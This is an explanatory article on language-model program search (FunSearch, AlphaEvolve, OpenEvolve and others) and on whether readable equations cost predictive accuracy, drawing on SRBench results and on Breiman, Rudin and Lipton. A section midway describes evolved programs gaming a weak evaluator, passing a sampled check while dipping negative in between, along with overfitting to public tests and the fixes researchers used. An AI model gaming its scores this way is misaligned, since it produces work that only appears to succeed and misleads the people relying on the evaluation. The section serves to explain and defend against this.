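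The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes tests that removed one part of the system at a time. The task was to build a set of 3,003 vectors. The full system succeeded in two runs out of five. With one program in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded once. It never succeeded without the skeleton, without evolution, or with only a single island. Five runs are too few to show that two programs in the prompt work better than one, but the average scores also suggested that the skeleton and evolution mattered most.

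The same researchers replaced the language model with random mutations, which they had tuned with FunSearch's best programs in mind. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short. This is good evidence that the language model contributed, though the random version did better than the researchers had expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop.

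Results also vary from run to run. All ten runs on one kind of bin-packing data beat the standard rules, but only four of 140 runs found the record-breaking cap set in eight dimensions (a problem explained below). One experiment of two million programs took two days and would cost about $800 to $1,400 on rented machines.

### Why search for a program instead of the answer

For bin packing, the program is the answer, because people want a rule they can apply to new items. In mathematics, the goal is often an object, such as a large set of points. A computer could search for the object directly, but FunSearch searches for a program that generates it.

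A cap set is a set of points, with every coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. On a three-by-three grid, the largest cap set has four points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. They build large cap sets from smaller ones using admissible sets, which are lists of vectors that obey certain rules.

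FunSearch found an admissible set of type A(24,17), in which every vector has 24 entries, 17 of them nonzero. The set contains 237,984 vectors, so writing it out takes about 5.7 million digits, but the program that generates it has only a few lines. The program gives each possible vector a priority, and the skeleton goes through the vectors in order of priority, keeping each one that breaks no rule.

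Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that most problems people care about are highly structured, and that structured objects tend to have short programs. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a search that favors short programs tries objects with low Kolmogorov complexity first. The argument fails for objects without structure, such as a random list of 237,984 vectors, which would have no description much shorter than the list itself.

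In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) note that improving an object by small steps often leads to a messy one that no small step can improve. Many of these dead ends may have no simple program, so a search over programs would rarely run into them. The researchers also point out that many different programs can generate the same good object, which gives the search several ways to reach it.

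The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* compares FunSearch with a standard solver that searches for the vectors directly, on admissible sets of five sizes. The solver succeeded only on the smallest, even with 1,024 copies running in parallel for at least 50 hours each, while FunSearch succeeded on four. When the researchers added restrictions to narrow each method's search, the solver succeeded on three sizes and FunSearch on all five.

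A few lines of code are also far easier to read than 5.7 million digits, but a reader who follows each line may still not see why the resulting set obeys the rules.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps FunSearch's loop and relaxes most of its limits. The *AlphaEvolve* paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems as follows.

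| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that can change | one function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to score a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines at once |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small ones; larger ones didn't help | the strongest available |
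| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, their results and background material |
| Scores | one | several |

The user puts special comments around the parts of the code that may change, and the rest serves as the skeleton. Several marked parts can evolve together. In one run on matrix multiplication, 15 mutations changed the optimiser, the starting values, the loss function and the range of settings to try.

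The model usually proposes an edit instead of rewriting the program. It quotes the exact passage to replace, then gives the new text. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains an image classifier, where a single reply adds three blocks to the network and changes the optimiser. For very short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite.

AlphaEvolve's prompts are much longer than FunSearch's and can include several earlier programs with their scores and outputs, instructions from the user, equations, and research papers. The language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to propose many edits quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to propose occasional better ones.

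Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap model, possibly because the cheap model's weaker suggestions add variety. On one fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions.

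#### Tests in stages and several scores

AlphaEvolve can test candidates in stages, running harder tests only on those that pass the easier ones. Suppose a full test takes an hour, a quick test takes a minute, and nine candidates in ten fail the quick one. Scoring 1,000 candidates then takes about 117 hours of computing instead of 1,000. However, a quick test may reject a program that would have done well on the full one.

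AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once, such as speed and accuracy. Novikov and colleagues report that this often improves the result even when the user cares about only one of the scores. They suggest this may be because programs that do well by different measures tend to have different structures, so the prompts contain more varied examples. A separate language model can grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as a program's simplicity.

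AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with ideas from the MAP-elites algorithm, which keeps the best candidate of each kind as well as the best overall. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. On matrix multiplication, results were worse without evolution, the background material, the evolving instructions, the stronger model or the freedom to edit the whole file. They averaged only three runs of each version, and the comparison comes from AlphaEvolve's developers.

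Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, questions some of the other claims. He found no experiment in a language other than Python, although the white paper does describe a change to a chip design written in Verilog. He also calls the extra settings a mixed blessing, because finding the right ones may take an unknown amount of experience and trial and error. The drop from millions of samples to thousands impressed him, and he wanted to know how the team had achieved it. Better models and fuller prompts probably account for some of the drop. Another likely reason is that, for many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve's programs carry out large searches of their own.

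### Search mode and generalizer mode

Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, distinguish between using it to evolve a program that builds an object and using it to evolve a program that searches for one.

In *search mode*, each evolved program is itself a search routine. The evaluator gives it the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, say 100 seconds, to improve it, then scores the routine by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. The winning routines tend to make large changes early in a run, when the objects are poor, and finer adjustments as the objects improve. The final object often comes from a chain of such routines, each starting from the previous one's result.

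In *generalizer mode*, the program must work for every input size. The evaluator runs it on a range of sizes and combines the results. For example, in an experiment on sets of points in finite geometry, Georgiev and colleagues averaged the scores over many large primes. They hoped AlphaEvolve would find good solutions for small sizes and then find a pattern that holds for all sizes.

A small puzzle shows the difference. Choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to n so that no three of them are evenly spaced, as 2, 5 and 8 are. A program in generalizer mode might use this rule:

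```
keep x if x − 1, written in base 3, contains no digit 2
```

For n = 14 the rule keeps 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13 and 14, and no choice of nine numbers works. For n = 9 it keeps only 1, 2, 4 and 5, although the five numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9 would also be allowed. A search routine swapping numbers in and out for a few seconds would easily find those five. But its result for n = 9 wouldn't help with n = 1,000, where the rule can be applied immediately.

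How readable AlphaEvolve's code is depends partly on the mode that produced it. A mathematician can read a general rule and try to prove it. Georgiev and colleagues say that search-mode programs are not easy to interpret, and they used this mode when they didn't need an interpretable result. Mathematicians can still study the object that a search finds, but the code that found it may be a collection of special-purpose adjustments.

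Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build an object directly suit problems with highly symmetric solutions, and that search routines suit other problems. Generalizer mode is harder to use well, and more data doesn't always improve it. For example, AlphaEvolve's programs generalized better when Georgiev and colleagues showed it earlier solutions only for small sizes, which seemed to encourage more basic ideas.

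### What the method needs

The method only works if a computer can score every candidate, which rules out problems where someone has to test each candidate by hand in a laboratory. Many mathematical problems qualify because their answers are much easier to check than to find.

The evaluator also has to use little computing time. FunSearch's experiment with two million programs used 160 evaluators for two days, an average of about 14 seconds per program. At 20 minutes per program, the same evaluators would have needed almost half a year. AlphaEvolve tries far fewer programs, so Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each. A thousand candidates would then take 100,000 hours, which few organizations besides Google can afford.

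A useful score must also show partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite theorem proving as an example of a task FunSearch can't do, because it is unclear how to score a nearly correct proof. Georgiev and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when they looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. A count of touching pairs would have given two cylinders that almost touch the same score as two far apart. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and more successful runs.

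Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* (2026) gives similar advice to paying users. It recommends continuous scores and an evaluator that always gives the same program the same score. It warns against starting from a program that is already near the best possible, which leaves little room to improve. It also tells users to tidy their code first, with clear names and short descriptions. It says confusing code makes the search worse, so legible code helps the language model as well as the human reader.

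#### How much help people give

Expert advice makes a large difference. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, another problem in finite geometry, on a plane with q² points. Without a hint, it found sets that left out on the order of q × log q points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, it found sets on that scale almost at once. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 1,030,000 points left out instead of 94,000. The hint included no method, but nobody could give even that hint with confidence for an unsolved problem.

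Accounts of the human effort differ. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out how to reward valid solutions. Both can be true if the mathematicians' problems came with a clear quantity to maximize and the other experts first had to find one. In 2025, Davis asked for the hours of work, the computing time and the failed attempts behind the published results. Georgiev and colleagues later described every problem they tried, including the failures, but their estimate of a few hours covers only the setup.

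### How candidates exploit a weak evaluator

Evolution selects for a high score, even when the score doesn't measure what the user intended. If a candidate can score well without solving the problem, a long search is likely to find it. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in their experiments and call it the "cheating phenomenon".

One cause was an evaluator that checked a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

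```
f(x) = 400 × (x − 0.5) × (x − 0.6)
```

passes, because it is zero at 0.5 and 0.6 and positive at every other point on the list. But at 0.55 it equals −1. A larger constant in front would make the dip as deep as one likes, and the function would still pass. If dips improve the score, the search will keep producing them. A finer list of points makes the gaps narrower without closing them, so a secure evaluator needs an argument that covers the points in between.

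Georgiev and colleagues found other loopholes in setups that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. The search also sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions that satisfied the rules, so they had to design an evaluator that avoided them.

A program can also fit the test cases too closely. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, partly on programming contest problems. Each system could see its score on public tests, and the researchers then scored its best programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. The sample is small, with 30 pairs of run and problem, but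 it is enough to show that a rising score during the search doesn't guarantee a better program.

#### Closing the loopholes

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by keeping some test cases out of the search. In one bin-packing experiment, FunSearch's researchers evolved rules on lists of 5,000 items and tested them on lists of 10,000. They also excluded any rule that explicitly used the number of bins, because it could depend on the size of the training lists.

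For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded every number in a candidate's answer to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking it, so an answer that was only approximately right failed.

Another safeguard is to restrict what the evolved code controls. When AlphaEvolve evolved a scheduling rule for Google's data centers, the rule could only rank machines that the existing system had found able to run a job. A bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. When AlphaEvolve edited low-level code directly, the evaluator compared the new code's outputs with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

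The evaluator also has to handle faulty or unsafe programs. Google Cloud advises users to stop any candidate after 30 minutes at most and give it a very low score. It also advises them to inspect the code before running it and reject certain commands, such as those that execute text as new code. Before starting a search, it recommends running deliberately broken programs through the evaluator to check that it catches them.

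### Access in 2026 and the open alternatives

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in 2025 and promised early access for selected academics. Google Cloud now offers it as a service to customers with a Gemini Enterprise license, and suggests uses such as molecular simulation, delivery routes and financial risk models.

Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve service writes the candidate programs, and the customer's own computers run and score them. An experiment can last up to seven days and try up to 100,000 programs, though the default is 100. Google Cloud recommends at most 50 files and 4,000 to 5,000 lines of code in total, including the parts the service can't change.

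AlphaEvolve users can combine up to two Gemini models. The default for new experiments has been Gemini 3.8 Flash since September 29, 2026, and the documentation lists Gemini 4 Argon as the default from October 26. The experiments in the 2025 white paper used Gemini 2.0, so their results are a poor guide to what the current service can do.

Researchers without access can use several open systems. DeepMind released FunSearch's code, and according to Davis it took serious work, mainly by Kit Fraser-Taliente, to turn it into something mathematicians could use. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, within weeks of the announcement. Later systems change parts of the loop:

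- ShinkaEvolve rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones and chooses among several language models as it goes.
- GEPA has the model write down lessons in plain language, which then guide the next changes.
- EvoX changes its own search strategy during a run.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system that uses islands, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. SkyDiscover, a framework for building such systems, responds to the complaint that existing ones are hard to modify because their parts depend closely on one another.

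Open systems also let outsiders examine the search by recording every program and prompt. Pelleriti and colleagues did this for 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, each lasting 100 rounds. The chain of ancestors leading to the best program was typically six steps long in mathematics and four in the contest problems, so most rounds contributed nothing to the final program. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted earlier. The study didn't include AlphaEvolve, so nobody outside Google can say whether it repeats or discards as much work.

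## Three views on what readability costs

DeepMind's researchers turned to program search partly because they wanted results that people could read. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads AI for science there, gives the history in *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had found new ways of multiplying matrices, but the team wanted solutions that were easier to interpret. Google also needed rules for assigning jobs to the computers in its data centers. Kohli says that a neural network trained by trial and error "might get better results" at this, but that engineers would rather have a piece of code because they wouldn't know how to debug the network if something broke.

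Kohli accepts that readable code may perform worse, but assumes that engineers gain enough from it to make up for the loss. Some researchers think readability reduces performance little or not at all, while others think it reduces performance a great deal whenever the pattern in the data has no short description. Still others doubt the benefit, because people often don't understand what they can read.

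### The case that readability costs little

This case starts from Romera-Paredes and colleagues' argument for FunSearch that structured problems tend to have short solutions. If they are right, restricting a search to short programs rules out many bad candidates and few good ones. They add that a language model learns from human-written code, so it tends to write code with similar traits. The random mutations of traditional genetic programming have no such bias.

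Short solutions also have less room to overfit. A polynomial of degree five has six constants, so it can fit all six of Kepler's planets exactly, whereas Kepler's law misses Saturn's year by 47 days. But the polynomial gives Neptune a year of about −4.6 million days, while Kepler's law is off by only about 30 days. This is an extreme case, since polynomials are unreliable outside the range of their data. Short programs can still overfit, because a long search can find one that fits the test cases by chance.

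Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that many different models usually do about equally well on noisy tabular data, so some are likely to be simple enough to read.

Readability can even improve performance if people use what they read to guide the next search. When FunSearch's researchers read one of its programs for building admissible sets, they noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They then searched only for sets with that symmetry, which let them tackle larger cases and improve their result. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), DeepMind's announcement of the system, presents this as a model for how people and program search can work together. It quotes Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, as saying of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something".

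Readable code also has practical advantages. In announcing AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues credit its data-center scheduling rule with "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that neural networks typically need specialized hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against a specification. Code is also easier to correct. An engineer who found that small gaps did no harm could delete the 50-point penalty from the made-up bin-packing rule described earlier. In a neural network, the same preference might be spread over thousands of weights.

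Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch's programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions". A raw solution here is something like the long list of vectors in an admissible set. Almost any program is easier to read than that, so the comparison doesn't establish that experts understand the programs. Fawzi and Romera-Paredes go further and say that FunSearch isn't a black box, because its programs describe how it arrived at its solutions. A program shows how to construct the set of vectors, but not how the search found the program.

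### The case that it costs performance

Breiman (2001) wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that in prediction, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. Breiman was a statistician who had spent 13 years as a consultant, and he thought his colleagues relied too much on simple equations that fitted their data badly.

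Breiman's main example was the decision tree, which makes a prediction by asking a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest builds perhaps 100 such trees, each with some randomness, and combines their votes. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow how 100 trees together produce a prediction. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten of his data sets. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognizing letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for predicting diabetes.

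Breiman also argued that an accurate black box can teach people more than a readable model that fits badly. He compared two models that predicted survival among 155 hepatitis patients from 19 measurements per patient. Logistic regression, which combines the measurements in a weighted sum, was wrong 17.4% of the time. Judging by its weights, measurements 7 and 11 seemed to matter most, but a model using only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time.

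The random forest was wrong 12.3% of the time. To find out which measurements it relied on, Breiman scrambled the values of each one in turn and counted the extra errors. Measurements 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. Someone who read the weights of the logistic regression would therefore have concentrated on the wrong measurements. The data set is small, and the forest's advantage is about eight patients, but the example supports Breiman's advice to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

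Not everyone accepted the dilemma even then. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin recalls that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models, replied to Breiman that his own models were both accurate and interpretable.

#### Patterns with no short description

Some papers still argue that readability conflicts with accuracy. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, says that rule sets, decision trees and linear models often have modest or low accuracy, particularly on complex tasks. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) attributes the conflict to a fundamental "cost" in expressivity, the range of functions that a model can represent. Its example is human language, which requires a very flexible model because its structure is unknown and highly complex.

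English verbs illustrate the problem on a small scale. One line of code that adds "-ed" gives the past tense of most verbs, but a program that gets every verb right also needs an entry for nearly every exception, such as "went" for "go" and "bought" for "buy". The pattern is real and learnable, but its full description is long. A search that favors short programs would find the "-ed" rule and miss the exceptions, which include many of the most common verbs.

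A programming language can in principle express anything a neural network can, since a programmer could paste the network's weights into a file of code. That file would be no easier to read than the network. The limit on what program search can express therefore comes from keeping the programs short. For example, the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions can form 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, but fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 90 bits. So fewer than one pattern in a thousand can be produced by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the plain list of answers.

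Real problems aren't random patterns, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues would reply, so the count can't show how often the trade-off arises in practice. The 2026 physics paper calls a highly complex model uninterpretable "by definition", which makes the trade-off partly a matter of wording, but whether a given problem needs such a model is a factual question.

#### Searching without gradients

Even when a short, accurate formula exists, a search may fail to find it. Training a neural network uses gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. One calculation covers all the weights, whether there are 31 or a billion. A search over formulas or programs usually gets only a score for each candidate, with nothing to show which part to change. This may be one reason FunSearch needed so many samples to improve a short function. On this argument, search should fall further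 behind training as the formulas or programs it must find get longer.

These systems also use gradients, so the contrast isn't absolute. PySR uses them to fit the constants in its formulas, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models trained with them. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve produced a program that used gradients to search for better algorithms.

Rudin's criticism of Breiman shows why it matters whether a readable model fails because of its form or because of the search. Breiman's B for the accuracy of decision trees was a grade for CART, a 1984 program that used rules of thumb to choose and prune each tree's branches. CART may have missed more accurate trees of the same size. Rudin reports that computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. Some of the inaccuracy that Breiman saw may therefore have come from a weak search.

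Readability may also cost experts' time. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) accepts that people can often build interpretable models as accurate as black boxes, but notes that doing so requires significant knowledge of the subject. It also quotes three physicists working on the Large Hadron Collider, Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson, who wrote in 2018 that "we should anticipate a trade-off between performance and interpretability" where neural networks are involved. (This is Kyle Cranmer, not the author of PySR.)

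### The case that readers gain less than they think

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton argues that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". One of his tests is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculations in a reasonable time. A weighted sum of 10,000 measurements fails this test, even though every step is a multiplication or an addition. Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a sum.

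He also separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A full decision tree with 20 levels of questions has 1,048,576 endpoints, but each prediction takes only 20 questions. A reader could follow any one prediction in a minute or two and still know almost nothing about the tree as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) classes symbolic regression as a method aimed at simulatability, because it searches for short expressions that people can inspect. Whether the method succeeds depends on how long the expressions have to be.

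Lipton's second test, *decomposability*, requires that each part of a model has an intuitive explanation. Even a short formula can mislead here. He gives the example of flu vaccination, which may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on which other facts the model includes. Here are some invented figures:

| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Not vaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
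| Old | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Young | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 14 (14%) |

Vaccinated people do better in both age groups but worse overall, because most of them are old. A formula that leaves out age would make vaccination seem to increase the risk. A reader could understand such a formula perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Breiman noticed that readable models can also contradict one another. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for an equation, and many of the resulting equations may be almost equally accurate but differ on which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same events. Rudin argues from the same effect that when many models are about equally accurate, at least one is likely to be readable. Both can be right,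 and if they are, a search may well find an accurate, readable equation that is wrong about the causes.

#### From equations to evolved programs

Herrmann and Pallez extend this doubt to program search. They call the bin-packing rules evolved by FunSearch and a later system "largely opaque even to domain experts", although anyone who knows Python can read them. They say they understood one of the rules only by running experiments on it, much as they would have studied a black box. They also found no later work that built on the ideas in these rules.

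Their evidence comes from a few programs for one problem. FunSearch's own work on admissible sets is a counterexample, because a symmetry in the code there led to better results. Experts have learned from some of the system's programs and failed to understand others, so readable form alone doesn't determine whether they can learn from a program.

Researchers can measure some of this directly. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey with questions based on Lipton's two tests. People chose a formula's output from several options, then answered questions about how the formula behaved as one variable changed within a range. For Kepler's law, one such question might be whether the length of the year always increases with distance. A correct answer shows that the formula is partly predictable, but not that the reader could explain it. Lipton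 therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition they mean.

### The facts in dispute

Breiman and Rudin disagree about how much performance people give up for a readable model. Lipton, like Herrmann and Pallez, questions what people get in return, and that doubt could be justified whether Breiman or Rudin is right. People could learn very little from a readable program that performs as well as a neural network, while a program that performs worse could be worth having because engineers can repair it. Lipton also warns against giving up predictive power without a good reason. He worries that building transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care.

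*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that people had argued about accuracy without any formal study of the statistical cost of interpretability, though it also describes some first attempts to measure it. The disagreements turn on five questions:

- Do searched equations predict as well as black-box models from tables of data? Rudin expects little difference when the outcomes are noisy, but accepts that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. Breiman expected simple models to lose accuracy on medical and financial data too.
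- Can short programs predict the behavior of people and animals as well as neural networks can? Behavior is noisy, which favors simple models on Rudin's argument. But it may also depend on many small influences, as the past tense depends on many exceptions, and then a short program would miss some of them.
- Does searching over code find better algorithms than other methods do? Romera-Paredes and colleagues expect it to do well on highly structured problems. If the lack of gradients is a serious handicap, its results should get worse, compared with those of trained networks, as the required programs get longer.
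- What do people learn from reading the results? Ellenberg's experience suggests that they find ideas they can use again. Herrmann and Pallez expect that they will often have to run experiments, as they would with a black box.
- What happens to legibility as the results grow? If structured problems have short solutions, better performance needn't require much more code. If accuracy depends on long lists of exceptions, the best programs will keep growing, and on Lipton's argument people will lose track of the whole long before they lose the ability to read a single line.

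## Do searched equations predict as well as black-box models?

In 2021, La Cava and colleagues tested 14 equation searches against seven other machine learning methods, and the most accurate method was an equation search. This result favors Rudin, who expects readable models to lose little accuracy on noisy tables, over Breiman, who expected a real loss. But about half of the tables came from an artificial formula, and the 2025 edition of the test left out the black-box models.

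### The 2021 test

In a test called SRBench, La Cava and colleagues had all 21 methods predict one column from the others in 122 tables of data. They tested only the equation searches on another 130 tables, which came from known formulas in physics and engineering.

Each method trained on three-quarters of a table's rows and predicted the rest. It did this ten times, with a new random split each time. An equation search could try up to 500,000 candidates or run for up to 48 hours per training run.

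The score was R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who always predicts the average:

```
R² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (squared errors of always predicting the average)
```

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average. A high R² can be misleading. For Kepler's six planets, the line 1,165 × a − 818 predicts the length of a year in days from a, the planet's average distance from the Sun in astronomical units. It has an R² of 0.985 but predicts a year of −365 days for Mercury.

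The table shows where some of the methods finished on the 122 tables.

| Place | Method | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operon | equation search |
| 2 | SBP-GP | equation search |
| 3 | FEAT | equation search |
| 4 | EPLEX | equation search |
| 5 | XGBoost | tree ensemble |
| 6 | LightGBM | tree ensemble |
| 9 | Random forest | tree ensemble |
| 18 | Multilayer perceptron | neural network |
| 21 | AI Feynman | equation search |

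The first four use genetic programming, as does PySR, which wasn't in the test. Operon's lead over every other method was statistically significant. SBP-GP's leads over XGBoost and LightGBM were also significant, while FEAT's was significant only over LightGBM.

Four of the top five equation searches, all but SBP-GP, also produced models 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the tree ensembles. If an ensemble had 100,000 nodes, these equations would have between 100 and 10,000. A patient reader could read an equation with 100 nodes, but hardly one with 10,000.

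AI Feynman came last, probably because few of these tables have the symmetries and separable parts it looks for, as La Cava and colleagues suggest.

The neural network's poor result is weak evidence about neural networks today, because the test included only one plain network and black-box methods for tables have improved since. Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026) report in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* that networks such as TabPFN now match or surpass the older approaches. These networks train once on a huge number of artificial tables and then make predictions for a new table.

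The developers of all four top methods also co-wrote SRBench. This overlap may have helped those methods, but they published their code and results so that others can check the ranking.

### What the Friedman tables do to the ranking

Half of the 122 tables were variations on the Friedman data sets, according to Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, who ran the next edition of SRBench. A computer generates these tables by choosing random inputs and calculating the output from a formula. The usual one is:

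```
y = 10 × sin(π × x1 × x2) + 20 × (x3 − 0.5)² + 10 × x4 + 5 × x5 + noise
```

Some versions add columns that have no effect on y. Apart from the noise, the formula has only 24 nodes, so an equation search can in principle find it exactly. A tree ensemble has to approximate the sine and the square with many small steps.

Aldeia and colleagues say that these tables biased the results. The bias probably favors equation searches, since a short formula is exactly what they look for. It could also change the order of the methods, because the published ranking averages over all the tables. Here is an invented example:

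| | Friedman half | Other half | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation search | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| Tree ensemble | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.770 |

The equation search ranks first overall, but the tree ensemble predicts better on real data. The results page for SRBench, which Cava Lab maintains, lets visitors view results on the Friedman datasets separately from the others.

Only 46 of the 122 tables contained real-world data. The 2021 ranking is therefore good evidence that equations can match tree ensembles when a short formula generated the data, but weaker evidence that they can do so on hospital records or house prices.

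### The 2025 edition left out the black boxes

Aldeia and colleagues increased the number of equation searches from 14 to 25, including PySR, and cut the 122 tables to 12. They dropped tables on which every method, or a simple linear regression, had an R² above 0.99. From the rest they chose 12 that differed from one another as much as possible, with at most three Friedman tables. They also added 12 small data sets from science, most with a well-known law, such as Kepler's.

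Each method had one processor core, six hours to tune its settings, and one hour for each of the 30 final runs per table. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, all based on genetic programming, were among the most accurate, but no method did best on every table, and some with poor overall results came first on one. On a table with 475 rows, FFX was the most accurate, while Rils-Rols was slightly less accurate but produced a smaller formula, so the better choice depends on how much accuracy the user would give up for a shorter result.

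Aldeia and colleagues also estimated how much electricity each method used. The two that used the most were written in Python. Operon came third, partly because it tunes its own settings during a run. Methods that ran on graphics processors used about as much as the rest. Consumption depended heavily on how each method was programmed and when it stopped, so these estimates are a poor guide to how much electricity each kind of search needs.

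The accuracy scores are optimistic because Aldeia and colleagues reported each method's best of 30 runs, chosen by its score on the test rows. In practice, a user can't choose a formula by its score on data they don't have yet. One dataset has only 47 rows, about 12 of them for testing, so the best of 30 scores can be high partly by luck.

All 25 methods in the 2025 edition of *SRBench* search for equations. It includes no XGBoost, random forest or ordinary neural network, so it can't show whether equations predict as well as black-box models. On its *SRBench* page, Cava Lab now asks researchers to compare new equation searches with the 2025 results instead of the 2021 tables, so those who do only that will compare equations only with other equations.

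#### Newer methods

Otte and colleagues compared the 2025 results with those of their own method, RASR, a neural network that takes a table and produces formulas for it. They trained it on about 62 million artificial tables, then with a reward for formulas that were short and predicted well on rows it hadn't used. RASR had the best average rank of 28 methods on the 12 tables, and its formulas averaged 27 nodes. PS-Tree ranked close behind but used around a hundred times as many nodes. Otte and colleagues acknowledge that 12 tables are too few for precise averages. None of the 28 methods is an ordinary black-box model, so this comparison doesn't show whether searched equations predict as well as black-box models either.

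The method in *Random Symbolic Boosting* (Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo, 2026) creates random formulas and finds the weighted sum that fits best, then repeatedly adds new random formulas to fit the remaining error. The paper reports first place on SRBench's real-world tables and results competitive with leading black-box models on 200 classification problems.

The resulting models are hard to call readable. In one experiment, each round used 8 × √n formulas for n training rows, for up to 200 rounds. For a table of 1,030 concrete mixtures, with 824 used for training, that is about 230 formulas a round and up to 46,000 in all. Each formula has at most a few operations, but nobody could follow the sum. If the reported results hold up, a model made of formulas can compete with black boxes when it doesn't have to be short.

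### What brevity costs and what the search misses

A short equation may predict worse than a black box because it is short or because the search missed a better short equation. The same two explanations are possible for Breiman's decision trees. Ranking search methods can't show which explanation is right, because every method may have missed the same formula.

Fong and Motani (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, dealt with this by trying every formula up to a fixed size on 34 of SRBench's data sets. For each size, they recorded the best R² that any formula achieved. This gives a Pareto front that doesn't depend on how good a particular search is. With it, the shortfall of a searched equation splits into two parts:

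```
black-box score − equation's score
    = (black-box score − best score at that size)     cost of brevity
    + (best score at that size − equation's score)    failure of the search
```

#### One data set worked through

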